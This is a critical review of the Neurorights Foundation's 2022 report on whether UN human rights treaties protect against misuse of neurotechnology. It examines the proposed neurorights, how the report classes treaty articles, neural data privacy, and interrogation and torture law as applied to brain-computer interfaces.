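# The Neurorights Foundation's 2022 report on neurotechnology and gaps in international human rights law

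## What the report is and how it tests seven treaties

Neurotechnology means methods that directly record or modify brain activity, from electrodes implanted in the brain to consumer headbands. In *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2022), Genser, Herrmann and Yuste asked whether the United Nations' human rights treaties protect people from misuse of these methods. They reviewed seven treaties and concluded that the treaties, and the official commentary and case law around them, are "ill-equipped" for the task. They called their report the first comprehensive review of international human rights law as applied to neurotechnology.

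All three authors hold posts at the Neurorights Foundation, which does research, outreach and advocacy on the ethics of neurotechnology. Jared Genser, its general counsel, is an international human rights lawyer, and Stephanie Herrmann is its staff attorney. Rafael Yuste, its chair, is a neuroscientist at Columbia University who led the researchers behind the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme that the Obama administration launched in 2013. The foundation campaigns for a set of rights it calls neurorights, so the authors measure the treaties against a standard they promote. According to Columbia News' *New Report Promotes Innovation and Protects Human Rights in Neurotechnology* (2022), the UN Secretary-General commissioned the report, but Genser and colleagues mention no commission and write that the foundation proposed the analysis itself after talks with senior UN officials.

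The report develops an argument from an earlier essay, *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), in which Yuste, Genser and Herrmann argued that existing treaties could not protect people adequately, called for new human rights, and listed a new treaty among their long-term aims. But they discussed only two treaty articles in any detail, those on privacy and on freedom of thought. The 2022 report adds a treaty-by-treaty reading and takes a more cautious approach, recommending that existing treaties be interpreted first and a new one considered later if gaps remain.

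### The devices and the treaty system

The report concerns brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which connect a brain to a computer or another machine. Regulators treat invasive BCIs, which are surgically implanted, as medical devices. Non-invasive BCIs, which are worn as helmets or headbands, usually count as consumer electronics and face few rules.

Whether a device reads from the brain or writes to it matters even more for human rights. Reading means recording brain activity and inferring something from it, as when an implant let a paralysed man communicate at 90 characters a minute with up to 99 percent accuracy. Writing means changing brain activity, as deep brain stimulators already do for people with Parkinson's disease. In 2019, researchers made a mouse drink by stimulating parts of its brain. Reading mainly threatens privacy, while writing threatens a person's control over what they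 think and do. Genser and colleagues expect devices that write to the brain to arrive "within the next several years", but shortly afterwards say that most of them may be more than a decade away.

A UN human rights treaty binds the states that ratify it. Those states elect a committee of experts, called a treaty body, which reviews how they behave and hears complaints from individuals if the state concerned has accepted that procedure. The Human Rights Committee, for example, is the treaty body for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Treaty bodies also publish detailed interpretations of particular provisions, which most call general comments and some call general recommendations. Lawyers dispute the legal force of these interpretations. The UN Human Rights Council separately appoints Special Rapporteurs, unpaid independent experts who each report on one theme or country.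 General comments matter most to the foundation's case because a committee can adopt or amend one at its own discretion, without states having to negotiate a new treaty.

### The five neurorights

Genser and colleagues assess the treaties against five criteria: identity, meaning a person's sense of self; agency, or free will; mental privacy, which protects thoughts against disclosure; fair access to mental augmentation; and protection from algorithmic bias, such as when racially biased software interprets brain signals. They credit the five to the Morningside Group, 25 neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers who met at Columbia in May 2017.

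Writing for the group in *Nature*, Yuste and Goering (2017), in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, instead listed four concerns: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They used the word "neurorights" for identity and agency, which they wanted international treaties to protect, and also asserted a right to keep neural data private. They proposed no rights for the other two concerns, but wanted guidelines to limit enhancing devices, strict regulation of military uses, and countermeasures against bias in the design of algorithms. By 2021 Yuste and colleagues had separated agency from identity and turned augmentation and bias into rights, so that a proposal to restrain augmentation had become a right to a fair share of it.

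The term "neurorights" was in use before the *Nature* article, although Genser and colleagues believe the group coined it. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) dates it to April 2017, some seven months before the article, when Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno used it in a BioMed Central blog post, *A new category of human rights*. The post accompanied their longer paper, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), which proposed four rights. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to decide whether and how to use neurotechnology oneself, including the freedom to refuse it. Mental privacy protects brain data against intrusion, and mental integrity protects against harmful manipulation. Psychological continuity protects a person's character from outside alteration, even when the alteration causes no harm. The list does not include fair access or algorithmic bias.

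Three months before the foundation published its review, Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, criticized the five rights on legal grounds in *Novel Neurorights* (2022). He focused on their wording on the website of the Neurorights Initiative, a Columbia think tank that grew out of Yuste's advocacy. He tested each right against criteria that the lawyer Philip Alston proposed in 1984. Under these criteria, a new human right should reflect a fundamentally important value, add something to existing law, be capable of very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to produce identifiable rights and duties.

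Bublitz thought few of the proposed rights met that standard. "Identity" might mean being the same person over time, having a certain character, or belonging to a group. Philosophers have disputed free will for centuries, and he thought the concept was unsuitable for courts to apply. A right to "equal access" could oblige states to provide devices, or only to treat people equally if devices are available. A right against algorithmic bias would not cover ordinary human bias, which may be worse. He considered mental privacy precise enough but redundant, because the general right to privacy already implies it. He also feared that labeling more interests as human rights would devalue the label.

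Ienca, who defends neurorights, had conceded part of this some months earlier. He faulted Yuste and his co-authors for treating agency, freedom of thought and free will as synonyms, and for deriving an entitlement from a mere ability. He classed access and bias as "corollaries" and noted that people also campaign against algorithmic bias in areas that don't involve the brain, such as finance and chatbots. To limit rights inflation, he proposes that lawyers treat neurorights by default as updated readings of existing rights and recognise a new right only when it passes tests such as Alston's. He still holds that neurorights add something to existing law, and points to genetics, where international declarations of 1997 and 2003 introduced a right not to know one's own genetic information.

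This defence works better for mental privacy and mental integrity, where Ienca finds the most agreement among scholars, than for the foundation's list of five rights. The vagueness also matters for the treaty review, because no one can judge whether a treaty falls short of a right to identity without knowing what that right requires.

### Sorting the articles

One of Bublitz's complaints was that no systematic review of the law backed the claim that human rights law had gaps. Genser and colleagues supplied such a review, although they do not cite him.

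The report covers seven of the UN's nine core human rights treaties. It leaves out the conventions on migrant workers and on enforced disappearance because these "do not as clearly highlight the protection gaps", which biases the sample towards finding gaps. For each treaty, the report examines how it bears on the five neurorights, and then whether its articles cover abuses outside those five. It reads the text together with the general comments, the committee's decisions on complaints, and the reports of relevant Special Rapporteurs. It then sorts the articles into those that arguably already protect people, those that a committee could interpret further so that they do, and those that do not. It also discusses each treaty's greatest gap and illustrates it with real and imagined devices. The report sets no threshold for how much protection an article must give to fall into one class rather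 than another.

The right to health shows the procedure at work. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to the "highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". That wording names no technology, so it can take in new treatments as medicine adopts them. Suppose that brain implants for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that can leave them unable to move or speak, become common enough to represent the highest attainable standard. States must then provide equal access to them. A headset that improves someone's performance in video games is another matter, and Genser and colleagues think it unlikely that the right will ever extend that far. A consumer device would qualify only if people came to use it widely for healthcare. Finally they read Article 12 with Article 2(1), under which states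 need only make progress within their available resources, so a patient could not insist on the implant at once. (For the duty to make treatment available they cite Article 12(2)(b), which is about environmental and industrial hygiene. The provision on medical services is 12(2)(d).)

Genser and colleagues list Article 12 as already protecting equal access to mental augmentation, but their reasoning, though careful, does not quite support that grade. Under that reasoning, the article covers an implant that restores communication, which is treatment, but not the gaming headset, which comes closer to augmentation.

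The report gives no totals. The table below was compiled for this reference from the report's chapters. It counts each article once, even if the chapters discuss several of its paragraphs.

| Treaty | Articles that already protect | Articles that could be interpreted to protect | Articles that do not protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | 1, 2 | 7, 8, 9, 14, 17, 18, 19 | 6 |
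| Convention against Torture (1984) | 1 | 2, 15 | none |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) | 12 | 15 | 6, 7, 13 |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 9 | none |
| Convention on racial discrimination (1965) | 5, 7 | 2, 4 | none |
| Convention on discrimination against women (1979) | none | 5, 10 | none |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) | none | 8, 17, 19 | none |
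| **Total** | **9** | **19** | **4** |

Articles 10 and 11 of the torture convention also appear under the heading for articles that do not protect. The count omits them because Genser and colleagues discuss them only as duties that follow from Article 2. Including them would raise the last total to six.

By this count, 28 of 32 articles either already protect people or could do so without any change to the treaty's wording. That is hard to reconcile with "ill-equipped" if the term means that the treaties cannot protect people. It fits a weaker claim, that the committees have not yet explained how the treaties apply.

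Even the four failures are open to doubt. For the rights to work and to education, Genser and colleagues recommend a revised general comment, as they do for articles they consider open to interpretation. They object that the existing comment on education focuses too much on violent punishment, and so does not cover a school that shames pupils by projecting their concentration levels onto a screen. By their own account, though, the comment condemns "public humiliation". On fair pay, they worry that biased algorithms will set wages from brain data, yet the article they quote guarantees equal pay for equal work "without distinction of any kind". Under the right to life, they discuss weapons that respond to a soldier's brain activity but do not explain why a ban on arbitrary killing would fail to cover a new kind of weapon.

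Genser and colleagues often treat a treaty's silence as a gap. In most chapters, they stress in bold type that neither the treaty nor its case law mentions neurotechnology. They also searched the Human Rights Committee's decisions for "artificial intelligence" and found only references to artificial ventilation and artificial light in prison cells. This silence proves little because, as Bublitz points out, drafters word human rights abstractly so that they cover cases nobody foresaw. Ambiguity is a fairer complaint. For instance, the Committee has never defined "conscience", and a definition might settle whether the word covers a person's sense of self.

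A true gap is a harm that the law, reasonably interpreted, does not cover, and the seven chapters contain few of them. Enhancement for healthy people is one, if anyone has a right to it. Another may be in the torture convention, which might not cover a painless wearable that extracts a prisoner's thoughts. The text of the race convention excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, although its committee narrowed that exclusion in a 2004 general recommendation. Most specialists would expect few gaps, since the dominant view in the literature, according to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, is that established rights already apply to most foreseeable uses of neurotechnology.

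Some of the protection that Genser and colleagues find missing is also in articles they did not examine. They name mental privacy and data protection as the weakest areas of the disability convention, but do not discuss its Article 22, which protects the privacy of personal and health information, or its Article 17, on physical and mental integrity. They also omit Article 16 of the children's convention, on privacy. In the civil and political covenant, they rely on Article 2, which bars discrimination only in the rights that the covenant itself contains. They do not discuss Article 26, a free-standing guarantee of equal protection that bears directly on algorithmic bias.

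### The findings and their consistency

Fair access and algorithmic bias come up most in the chapters on disability, race and sex. The disability convention addresses them best. Its definition of communication includes "augmentative and alternative" modes, and Article 4 obliges states to promote new technologies suited to people with disabilities, with priority for affordable ones. A government that withheld speech-restoring BCIs from people who needed them would struggle to defend that decision under the convention. Genser and colleagues are concerned that, if access improves, people with disabilities may become the heaviest users of these devices, and companies would then hold a disproportionate amount of their brain data.

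Genser and colleagues use electroencephalography (EEG) as an example of how racial bias can arise. EEG records brain activity through electrodes that must adhere to the scalp. Researchers who want clean data consider hair length and type, and may end up excluding people of colour from their datasets. Tools built on such data could then miss epilepsy or stroke in those groups. Genser and colleagues write that Article 5 of the race convention, which guarantees equality before the law in a long list of rights, implicitly protects all five neurorights. They also write that Article 7, on combating prejudice through education and culture, is in principle "full coverage" of them. But in the same chapter they name fair access and algorithmic bias as the convention's largest gaps.

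Part of this can be reconciled, because the report also notes that no article sets safeguards for the stage when engineers design a device, and an article can forbid a discriminatory result without preventing a biased design. The claim about all five neurorights still goes too far. Article 5 guarantees that people enjoy their rights equally, whatever their race, so a state that read everyone's thoughts alike would not breach it.

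The chapter on the women's rights convention (CEDAW) is the thinnest. Genser and colleagues find no article that currently protects women with regard to neurotechnology. They suggest that the duty to combat stereotypes, in Article 5, could cover software that monitors factory workers' emotions and labels women unproductive. They also write, mistakenly, that the convention's general recommendations do not mention technology of any kind. General Recommendation No. 35, from 2017, addresses violence against women online and in other digital environments.

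The chapter on civil and political rights contains a similar contradiction. According to its introduction, the covenant does not meaningfully address fair access or algorithmic bias, but a page later the chapter states that Articles 1 and 2 together "implicitly" address all five neurorights.

These inconsistencies weaken the overall ranking, in which agency is the best protected neuroright, freedom from algorithmic bias comes second and identity comes last. Genser and colleagues find at least some protection for agency and identity in four treaties each, and for freedom from bias in five. The ranking must therefore rest on the quality of protection rather than the number of treaties. Free will is a familiar idea throughout human rights law, whereas no committee has explained what identity means or what would disrupt it. That judgement is plausible, but Bublitz's objection applies again, because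 the foundation has not settled the meaning of identity either. Yuste and colleagues defined it in 2021 as the ability to control one's physical and mental integrity, but a year later the foundation's definition was a sense of self.

The last general finding is that broad provisions adapt to neurotechnology better than detailed ones. In the disability convention, for example, the opening articles on purpose, definitions and principles already protect people, while the specific duties on research and accessibility need further interpretation. But Genser and colleagues apply this principle inconsistently. They praise "assistive technologies" as a term wide enough for any new device, then fault the duty to promote "new technologies" for not mentioning neurotechnology. They also describe dignity, liberty and privacy as "very generic terms" that need more specificity. A treaty can keep its broad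 wording while a general comment supplies the detail. The Committee on the Rights of the Child took this approach in 2021, when it wrote in General Comment No. 25 that states should prohibit neuromarketing directed at children.

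## Neural data and the right to mental privacy

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. The Human Rights Committee reads it as covering interference by companies and private individuals as well as by states, which matters because companies sell wearable neurotechnology. In the most concrete part of their case, Genser and colleagues want the Committee to interpret how the article applies to neural data, meaning information recorded from the brain or nervous system and whatever someone infers from it.

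### The stored recording

Article 17 permits a state to interfere with privacy only under a law that complies with the covenant, and only if the interference is proportionate to its aim and necessary in the particular case. Genser and colleagues think mass surveillance of brain activity would probably fail this test, because it would be neither necessary nor the least intrusive method. They worry more about data that a state collects and discloses lawfully. They write that the Committee's case law does not limit lawful disclosures to relevant information.

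The report gives the example of an EEG that a government agency stores and later discloses. Suppose a public clinic records a woman's EEG to check for epilepsy and keeps the file. At the time, a specialist can find little in it besides seizure activity. Ten years later, another agency lawfully requests the file to confirm the diagnosis, but by then software can also estimate her mood or her risk of dementia from the same recording. The clinic would then disclose facts it never meant to collect and that have nothing to do with the request. A tax return doesn't pose this problem, because its contents are known when it is filed.

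Existing law offers more protection than this account suggests. On disclosure, Genser and colleagues cite one decision, from 1993, in which the Committee found a complaint about tax information inadmissible because existing rules allowed the disclosure. They do not mention a passage in the Committee's General Comment No. 16, from 1988, under which authorities may call only for private information that is "essential in the interests of society". That is close to a rule of relevance. The necessity test also supports such a rule, since a state can hardly claim that it needed to release data nobody had asked for. The remaining problem is that no judge can decide whether a recording's contents are relevant until someone knows what they are.

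Genser and colleagues propose several additions to the general comment. States should collect only "narrowly relevant" data, a principle known as data minimisation, and should limit the sharing of brain data to specified circumstances. They would also borrow the Special Rapporteur on privacy's rule on genetic data, which lets an organisation process the data only with safeguards, and only if the law prescribes it or the person consents. Once the data has served its purpose, the organisation must destroy it unless the person agrees otherwise.

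The duty to destroy protects stored EEG data best, because nobody can analyse a recording again once it has been deleted. Minimisation helps less, because electrodes cannot record only the part of the signal that shows epilepsy. However, a headset company could keep the concentration score its software calculates and delete the raw recording.

In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled on a similar dispute. It found that Emotiv, a San Francisco company, had failed to protect the brain data of Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator who had bought its EEG headset. José Muñoz, who contributed to an amicus brief supporting Girardi, described the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). Girardi could not see his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence. Emotiv kept users' data in its cloud even after they deleted their accounts,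 and its policy let it share the data for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. The judges applied Chile's constitution, which lawmakers had amended in 2021 to protect brain data, so the ruling does not settle whether Article 17 alone would have been enough.

### What companies promise

In 2022 the foundation asserted that many consumer companies keep brain data irrevocably and can sell it to anyone. It later examined the evidence in *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), which covers 30 companies whose devices the public can buy online. The report compares their privacy policies and user agreements with global data protection standards. The foundation also wrote to the companies with questions, and 11 replied.

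| Finding | Companies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Appear to have access to users' neural data, with no meaningful limits | 29 |
| Publish a privacy policy that covers the device | 22 |
| Mention neural data explicitly | 13 |
| Say they may share personal information with third parties | 20 |
| Say they cannot share it | 1 |
| Imply that they sell data | 2 |
| Say they do not sell data | 4 |
| Let users withdraw consent, at least in some circumstances | 16 |
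| Give users a right to delete data | 14 |
| Mention efforts to collect less data | 4 |
| Mention encryption | 6 |
| Promise to notify users of a security breach | 5 |

Some of the study's headline figures count companies as permitting a practice when their policies are unclear or do not mention it. The claim that 29 companies "can and may" transfer data to third parties includes nine whose policies are unclear, and the claim that over 85 percent could sell data relies on 24 companies that do not mention sales. The study also says that 60 percent of companies tell users nothing about their neural data, but its own counts give 17 of 30, or 57 percent. It acknowledges that policy documents cannot show what a company actually does. Its numbers are much stronger evidence for the complaint that buyers cannot find out what happens to their data than for the 2022 claim about irrevocable retention,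 since nearly half the companies offer deletion.

Treating silence as permission is fairer in the United States than elsewhere. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), the only federal rule on neural data is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in the Federal Trade Commission Act. The act does not require companies to publish a privacy policy or to let customers see, correct or delete their data. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (2026), thinks some of the commission's other rules probably apply too, including one on health data breaches.

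These are failures of national law. Article 17 already entitles everyone to "the protection of the law" against interference with privacy, so a state that lets companies do as they like with brain recordings is arguably in breach of it. A clearer general comment would help people argue that, but only legislation would change the companies' terms.

### Factories, classrooms and courts

Genser and colleagues draw their main examples of monitoring from China. At a factory in Hangzhou, production line workers allegedly wore hats and helmets that read their brain signals, and software looked for emotional changes that might affect productivity. Genser and colleagues note that *MIT Technology Review* doubted the data was reliable, but they still expect the practice to spread and fear that employers will reward people for thinking in a particular way. If the helmets do not work, workers face a different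 problem that is at least as serious, because a manager could punish them for moods they never had.

In 2018 BrainCo, a US company, donated 50 of its Focus1 headbands to a primary school in eastern China. The headbands estimated each pupil's attention, and a screen showed the results to the whole class as rockets. Parents complained that the school was using their children as "guinea pigs", and it reportedly ended the programme. In their chapter on economic and social rights, Genser and colleagues conclude that the right to education would permit "unfettered use" of the device if pupils and parents accepted it and it served education. In their chapter on children, they cite this discussion for the opposite point, that such use "may not be wholly unfettered" even with parents' consent.

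Neither case tests Article 17, because China signed the civil and political covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. China is bound by the economic and social covenant, which has no article on privacy, and by the children's convention, which has one. For a worker in Hangzhou, the legal gap is therefore China's failure to ratify the civil and political covenant, which a general comment cannot fix.

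The fair-trial argument is more speculative. Genser and colleagues imagine police who put a headset on a suspect during questioning, translate the suspect's thoughts, and use them to decide on the charges. They argue that this would undermine the presumption of innocence in Article 14, since a prosecutor who has seen someone's private thoughts is more likely to indict. They add that racial bias could affect both who must wear the headset and how an algorithm interprets the signal.

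The presumption of innocence is a weak basis for this argument because it requires the prosecution to prove guilt but does not stop police from gathering strong evidence before a trial. Article 14(3)(g), which protects people from being compelled to testify against themselves or confess, is a much better basis. The foundation's chapter on torture refers back to a discussion of Article 14(3), but the chapter on the covenant contains none. Genser and colleagues therefore never address the hardest question, whether a brain recording resembles testimony, which a suspect may refuse to give, or a blood sample, which many courts let police take without consent. GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* reports that the Human Rights Council has asked states about neurotechnology in the administration of justice.

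### Can mental privacy be absolute?

In their methodology, Genser and colleagues write that the right to mental privacy "is absolute" and that any state interference without consent should count as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. In the chapter on torture, they write instead that the right "should be" absolute. An absolute right allows no exceptions, even in an emergency. Yet under Article 14 they accept that authorities may collect neurological data from suspects and detainees without consent in "the narrowest circumstances", if the law regulates it. They suggest the law on polygraphs as a guide, and note that US courts have let employers and police require polygraph tests in limited cases. The rule they borrow from genetic data also accepts legal authorization in place of consent.

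These positions contradict each other, and the absolute one has strange results. Under it, a doctor in a public hospital who ran an EEG on an unconscious patient, with no guardian there to consent, would be inflicting degrading treatment. A more workable rule would let states record brain signals without consent in a few defined situations, but never use them to find out what someone thinks.

Existing law comes close to recognizing a right to mental privacy. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and allows limits only on how people manifest a religion or belief. The Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment No. 22 (1993) that the covenant permits no limits on freedom of thought, and that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". Genser and colleagues cite this comment repeatedly, including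 to point out that it does not define "conscience", but do not mention that passage. They also refer to "lawful restrictions on freedom of thought", which the covenant does not allow.

Bublitz, who had already criticised the five neurorights, gave a fuller legal reply in *Neurotechnologies and human rights* (2024). He argues that every worrying use of neurotechnology interferes either with bodily and mental integrity or with privacy, and that severe interferences may also affect freedom of thought or human dignity. On his account, keeping the stored EEG file would engage privacy, which a state may limit for good reason. Extracting an unspoken political opinion from it would also engage freedom of thought, which a state may not limit. He concludes that no considerable gaps are evident at the general level at which human rights operate.

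Bublitz acknowledges that he is arguing for how courts should read the law. He calls freedom of thought "practically irrelevant" to date and writes that courts may not accept his definitions. In a 2025 UOC interview, *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, he said he hoped courts and human rights bodies would adopt his reading. He also had trouble keeping the protection absolute. In the same interview, he called for "non-negotiable red lines" against revealing thoughts without consent but allowed exceptions, in "extraordinary circumstances", to a ban on non-consensual interventions.

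His reply also depends on whether neural data counts as thought. A voltage trace is not a thought, and neither is a seizure or a lapse of attention. Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* gives the example of brain data collected from a driver, and argues that no common interest could justify searching it for the driver's political orientation, religious beliefs or values. Checking the same data for signs of sleep might be justified. On this view, Article 18 covers what someone tries to learn from a recording, while the recording itself gets only the weaker protection of Article 17.

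Genser and colleagues could answer that this protection arrives too late. Article 18 gives no reason to delete a recording while nobody can decode thoughts from it, and by the time somebody can, a company or an agency may have held it for years. They could add that the Committee wrote about people compelled to reveal their thoughts, whereas a customer who clicks "accept" is not compelled. Their own remedy does not require sorting thoughts from other signals. In an article published that September, Genser (2022) proposed a standard based on consent, which would let people decide when anyone monitors their brain activity. The foundation's later study shows the weakness of that standard, since only four of the 30 companies met all its criteria for keeping customers informed.

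Bublitz also wants human rights bodies to spell out how existing rights apply to neurotechnology, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the lack of such guidance amounts to a gap in the law.

### What brain recordings reveal

The case for urgency depends on what devices can decode, and Genser and colleagues make serious mistakes about this. They twice cite a study as reporting "91% accuracy in using EEGs" to predict suicidal thoughts, once when discussing pretrial detention and once in the chapter on race. *Machine learning of neural representations of suicide and emotion concepts* (2017), by Just, Pan and colleagues, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), not EEG. fMRI tracks blood flow in the brain while a person lies in a large scanner.

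Just and colleagues compared 17 young people who had suicidal thoughts with 17 who did not. They recorded their responses to words such as "death", "cruelty" and "carefree", and trained a program to tell the two groups apart. It classified 31 of the 34 correctly (91 percent). The researchers already knew which participants had suicidal thoughts, so the program was not making predictions in the ordinary sense. Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023) reports that the team had scanned 79 young adults in all and that reviewers had objected to the paper before it appeared.

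The researchers retracted the study in April 2023 over the validity of their method, as Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) reported. The foundation could not have known that in May 2022, but Verstynen (2021), a neuroscientist at the same university as Just, had posted a critical re-analysis more than a year earlier. The main problem was overfitting. The researchers had chosen the most revealing features using the same people they then tested the program on, which inflates the result. Even a sound version of the study would provide little evidence about detainees. When the paper came out, an expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that such scanning was available only in advanced research institutions and required cooperative patients.

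Genser and colleagues also wrote that technology already turned the thoughts of people with ALS into text or speech, and that wearable devices would do the same "within a few years". They overstated what the existing technology could do. The 2021 implant that let a paralysed man communicate decoded his attempts to move his hand as if he were holding a pen. A 2018 device from the MIT Media Lab, which they described as an invasive BCI that transcribed thoughts, was a wearable that picked up muscle signals in the face and jaw when people silently spoke words to themselves.

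Implants have since moved closer to what the foundation feared. In August 2025, a Stanford-led team reported decoding sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. The implants could also pick up numbers as participants silently counted shapes on a screen, though nobody had asked them to communicate the numbers. The team therefore tested keeping the decoder off until the user thought of a password.

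Progress without surgery has been slower. In February 2025 researchers at Meta decoded sentences as volunteers typed them. They got about a third of the characters wrong using magnetoencephalography, which needs a bulky scanner in a shielded room, and about two thirds wrong using EEG, the method that consumer headbands use. The volunteers were also moving their fingers, not merely thinking. In April 2024 the foundation wrote only that wearables were "beginning to have some of these capabilities". In November 2026 Antonopoulos still attributed the emerging ability to read thoughts to implants, but linked in support to a 2023 University of Texas decoder that used an fMRI scanner rather than an implant.

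The argument about the stored EEG still holds after these corrections, since it requires only that future software will be able to extract more from a recording than today's can. There may be a limit to how much more, because scalp electrodes pick up the blurred activity of very large numbers of neurons through the skull, and no software can recover details that the electrodes never registered.

### Regulating the source or the use

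If the danger of a recording lies in what someone later infers from it, lawmakers could regulate the inference instead of the recording, as Muñoz argues in The Transmitter. US states define neural data differently, which makes it hard for neuroscientists to collect and share recordings, and he thinks rules about use would protect people "without freezing science". The foundation's genetic-data rule illustrates his concern, because a laboratory that had to destroy its recordings at the end of each project could not share them with other researchers for reuse.

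In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) likewise want to protect people from inferences about their minds, whatever technology produces them. Oxley runs Synchron, a company that makes brain implants, and would benefit from rules that do not single out neural data. The argument still has merit, because a camera or a smartwatch can also be used to guess someone's mood, and that person has little reason to care which device was involved.

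But rules about use would not fully address Girardi's complaint, which was partly that Emotiv kept his recordings and would not let him see them without paying. Lawmakers also cannot easily restrict uses that nobody has thought of yet, and the foundation's argument is strongest for those uses. Such rules also offer little protection once someone has stolen the data.

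## Mental integrity, identity and coercion

States may limit the right to privacy for good reason, but international law allows no exceptions to the ban on torture and ill-treatment, even in war. It therefore matters whether brain recording falls under the right to privacy or under the ban. Genser and colleagues give the example of police using a wearable BCI to extract a confession. They argue that if the device causes no injury or suffering, its use might not count as torture or as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Police would then have an incentive to choose it over methods that the law clearly forbids.

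No headset can do this today. In *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, Andrew (2025) writes that neural signals remain hard to interpret reliably. An unreliable device would still be dangerous, because a court might mistake a software error for a suspect's admission.

### Torture without pain

Article 1 of the Convention against Torture defines torture as the intentional infliction of "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental" for a purpose such as obtaining a confession. A public official must inflict it, instigate it or consent to it. The example meets the conditions about purpose and officials, so whether it is torture depends on whether the detainee suffers severely.

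A painless procedure can still cause suffering. Someone who sees their private thoughts appear on a screen and cannot stop it may feel fear, shame and helplessness. The UN Human Rights Council's *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020) is about psychological torture. In it, Nils Melzer, then the Special Rapporteur on torture, wrote that torture need not involve severe physical pain, and criticised states that treat purely mental methods as "torture light". Whether a headset interrogation caused severe suffering would depend on facts such as how long it lasted and what the police threatened.

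The case is harder when a detainee never finds out that neurotechnology was used on them, because they feel nothing at the time and know of nothing to complain about afterwards. Genser and colleagues mention a device that officers put on someone who is asleep, and a 2024 United Nations report lists the ability to bypass a person's awareness among the features that make neurotechnologies unique.

Genser and colleagues contrast the headset with a device that officials implant by force, which they consider plainly torture because the surgery inflicts pain. But a surgeon would normally use anaesthetic. If the operation is still torture, as most people would agree, then pain cannot be the only test. Surgery is also an odd place to draw the line. Suppose police arrest a man with ALS and intercept the signal from his existing speech implant. They perform no surgery, but they obtain the same thoughts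 that a forced implant would have given them. Genser and colleagues want general comments to distinguish invasive from non-invasive BCIs, which would address the surgery but not the extraction of thoughts.

Melzer offered a way to extend the definition. In a passage that Genser and colleagues quote, he considered acts that cause "the profound disruption of a person's mental identity, capacity or autonomy". He thought it would contradict the purpose of the ban to exclude such acts only because someone had used drugs, hypnosis or other means to suppress the victim's experience of suffering.

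This closes part of the gap. Genser and colleagues fear that interrogators could use transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current through the scalp, to help suspects withstand longer questioning or to keep them awake for days. On Melzer's view, interrogators could not argue in their defence that the stimulation had dulled the pain. The Committee against Torture had already recognised in *Bairamov v. Kazakhstan* (2014) that sleep deprivation may amount to torture.

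Melzer's argument is less useful against a device that only records, because such a device does not suppress any suffering and leaves the detainee's mind as it was. His working definition of psychological torture requires "severe mental pain or suffering", even if one counts losing the power to stay silent as a profound loss of autonomy. A Special Rapporteur's opinion also does not bind states.

The Organization of American States adopted a clearer text in 1985, the Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture. Its definition of torture includes methods intended to obliterate a victim's personality or diminish their capacities, "even if they do not cause physical pain or mental anguish". The UN convention, adopted a year earlier, has no such clause, which supports the foundation's claim that the UN definition is too narrow. But even the Inter-American wording would probably not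 cover silent recording, which does not diminish anyone's capacities.

### Ill-treatment, experiments and liberty

Cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment has a lower threshold than torture. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans such treatment without defining it, and in General Comment No. 20 (1992) the Human Rights Committee declined to list the acts covered. The Committee wrote that the article protects "both the dignity and the physical and mental integrity of the individual". A complainant could cite that sentence to argue that an affront to dignity is enough to breach the article. Genser and colleagues quote the comment on the subject of experiments but do not mention the sentence.

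European case law also helps, although it does not bind UN committees. In *Keenan v. United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights wrote that the treatment of a mentally ill person could breach the ban on ill-treatment even if the person could not point to any specific ill effects. A detainee who sleeps through a brain recording is in a similar position.

*Jalloh v. Germany* (2006) is closer to the confession example. Police held down a suspected drug dealer while a doctor forced an emetic into him through a tube, and he vomited a small bag of cocaine. The court ruled that this was inhuman and degrading treatment and that using the drugs as evidence had made his trial unfair. But it relied partly on the force, the pain and the risk to his health, so someone who had worn a painless headset would have a weaker case.

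Genser and colleagues also leave out Article 10 of the covenant, which requires states to treat everyone they detain with humanity and respect for their dignity. This requirement applies even when there is no pain or injury. It would protect a suspect in custody, but not someone who came to the police station voluntarily.

The second sentence of Article 7 forbids medical or scientific experimentation without a person's free consent. Genser and colleagues conclude that it would not cover police who use a device as a polygraph, because the police are not doing research. They suggest that the Committee define an experimental setting broadly enough to include a state monitoring its population, which goes far beyond the word's ordinary meaning. According to the Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, researchers have tried many applications only in clinical settings, and their efficacy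 varies widely. A simpler argument for the near future is therefore that an officer who used one of these on a suspect would in effect be testing it. This argument would weaken once the technology became reliable, which is when detainees would need protection most.

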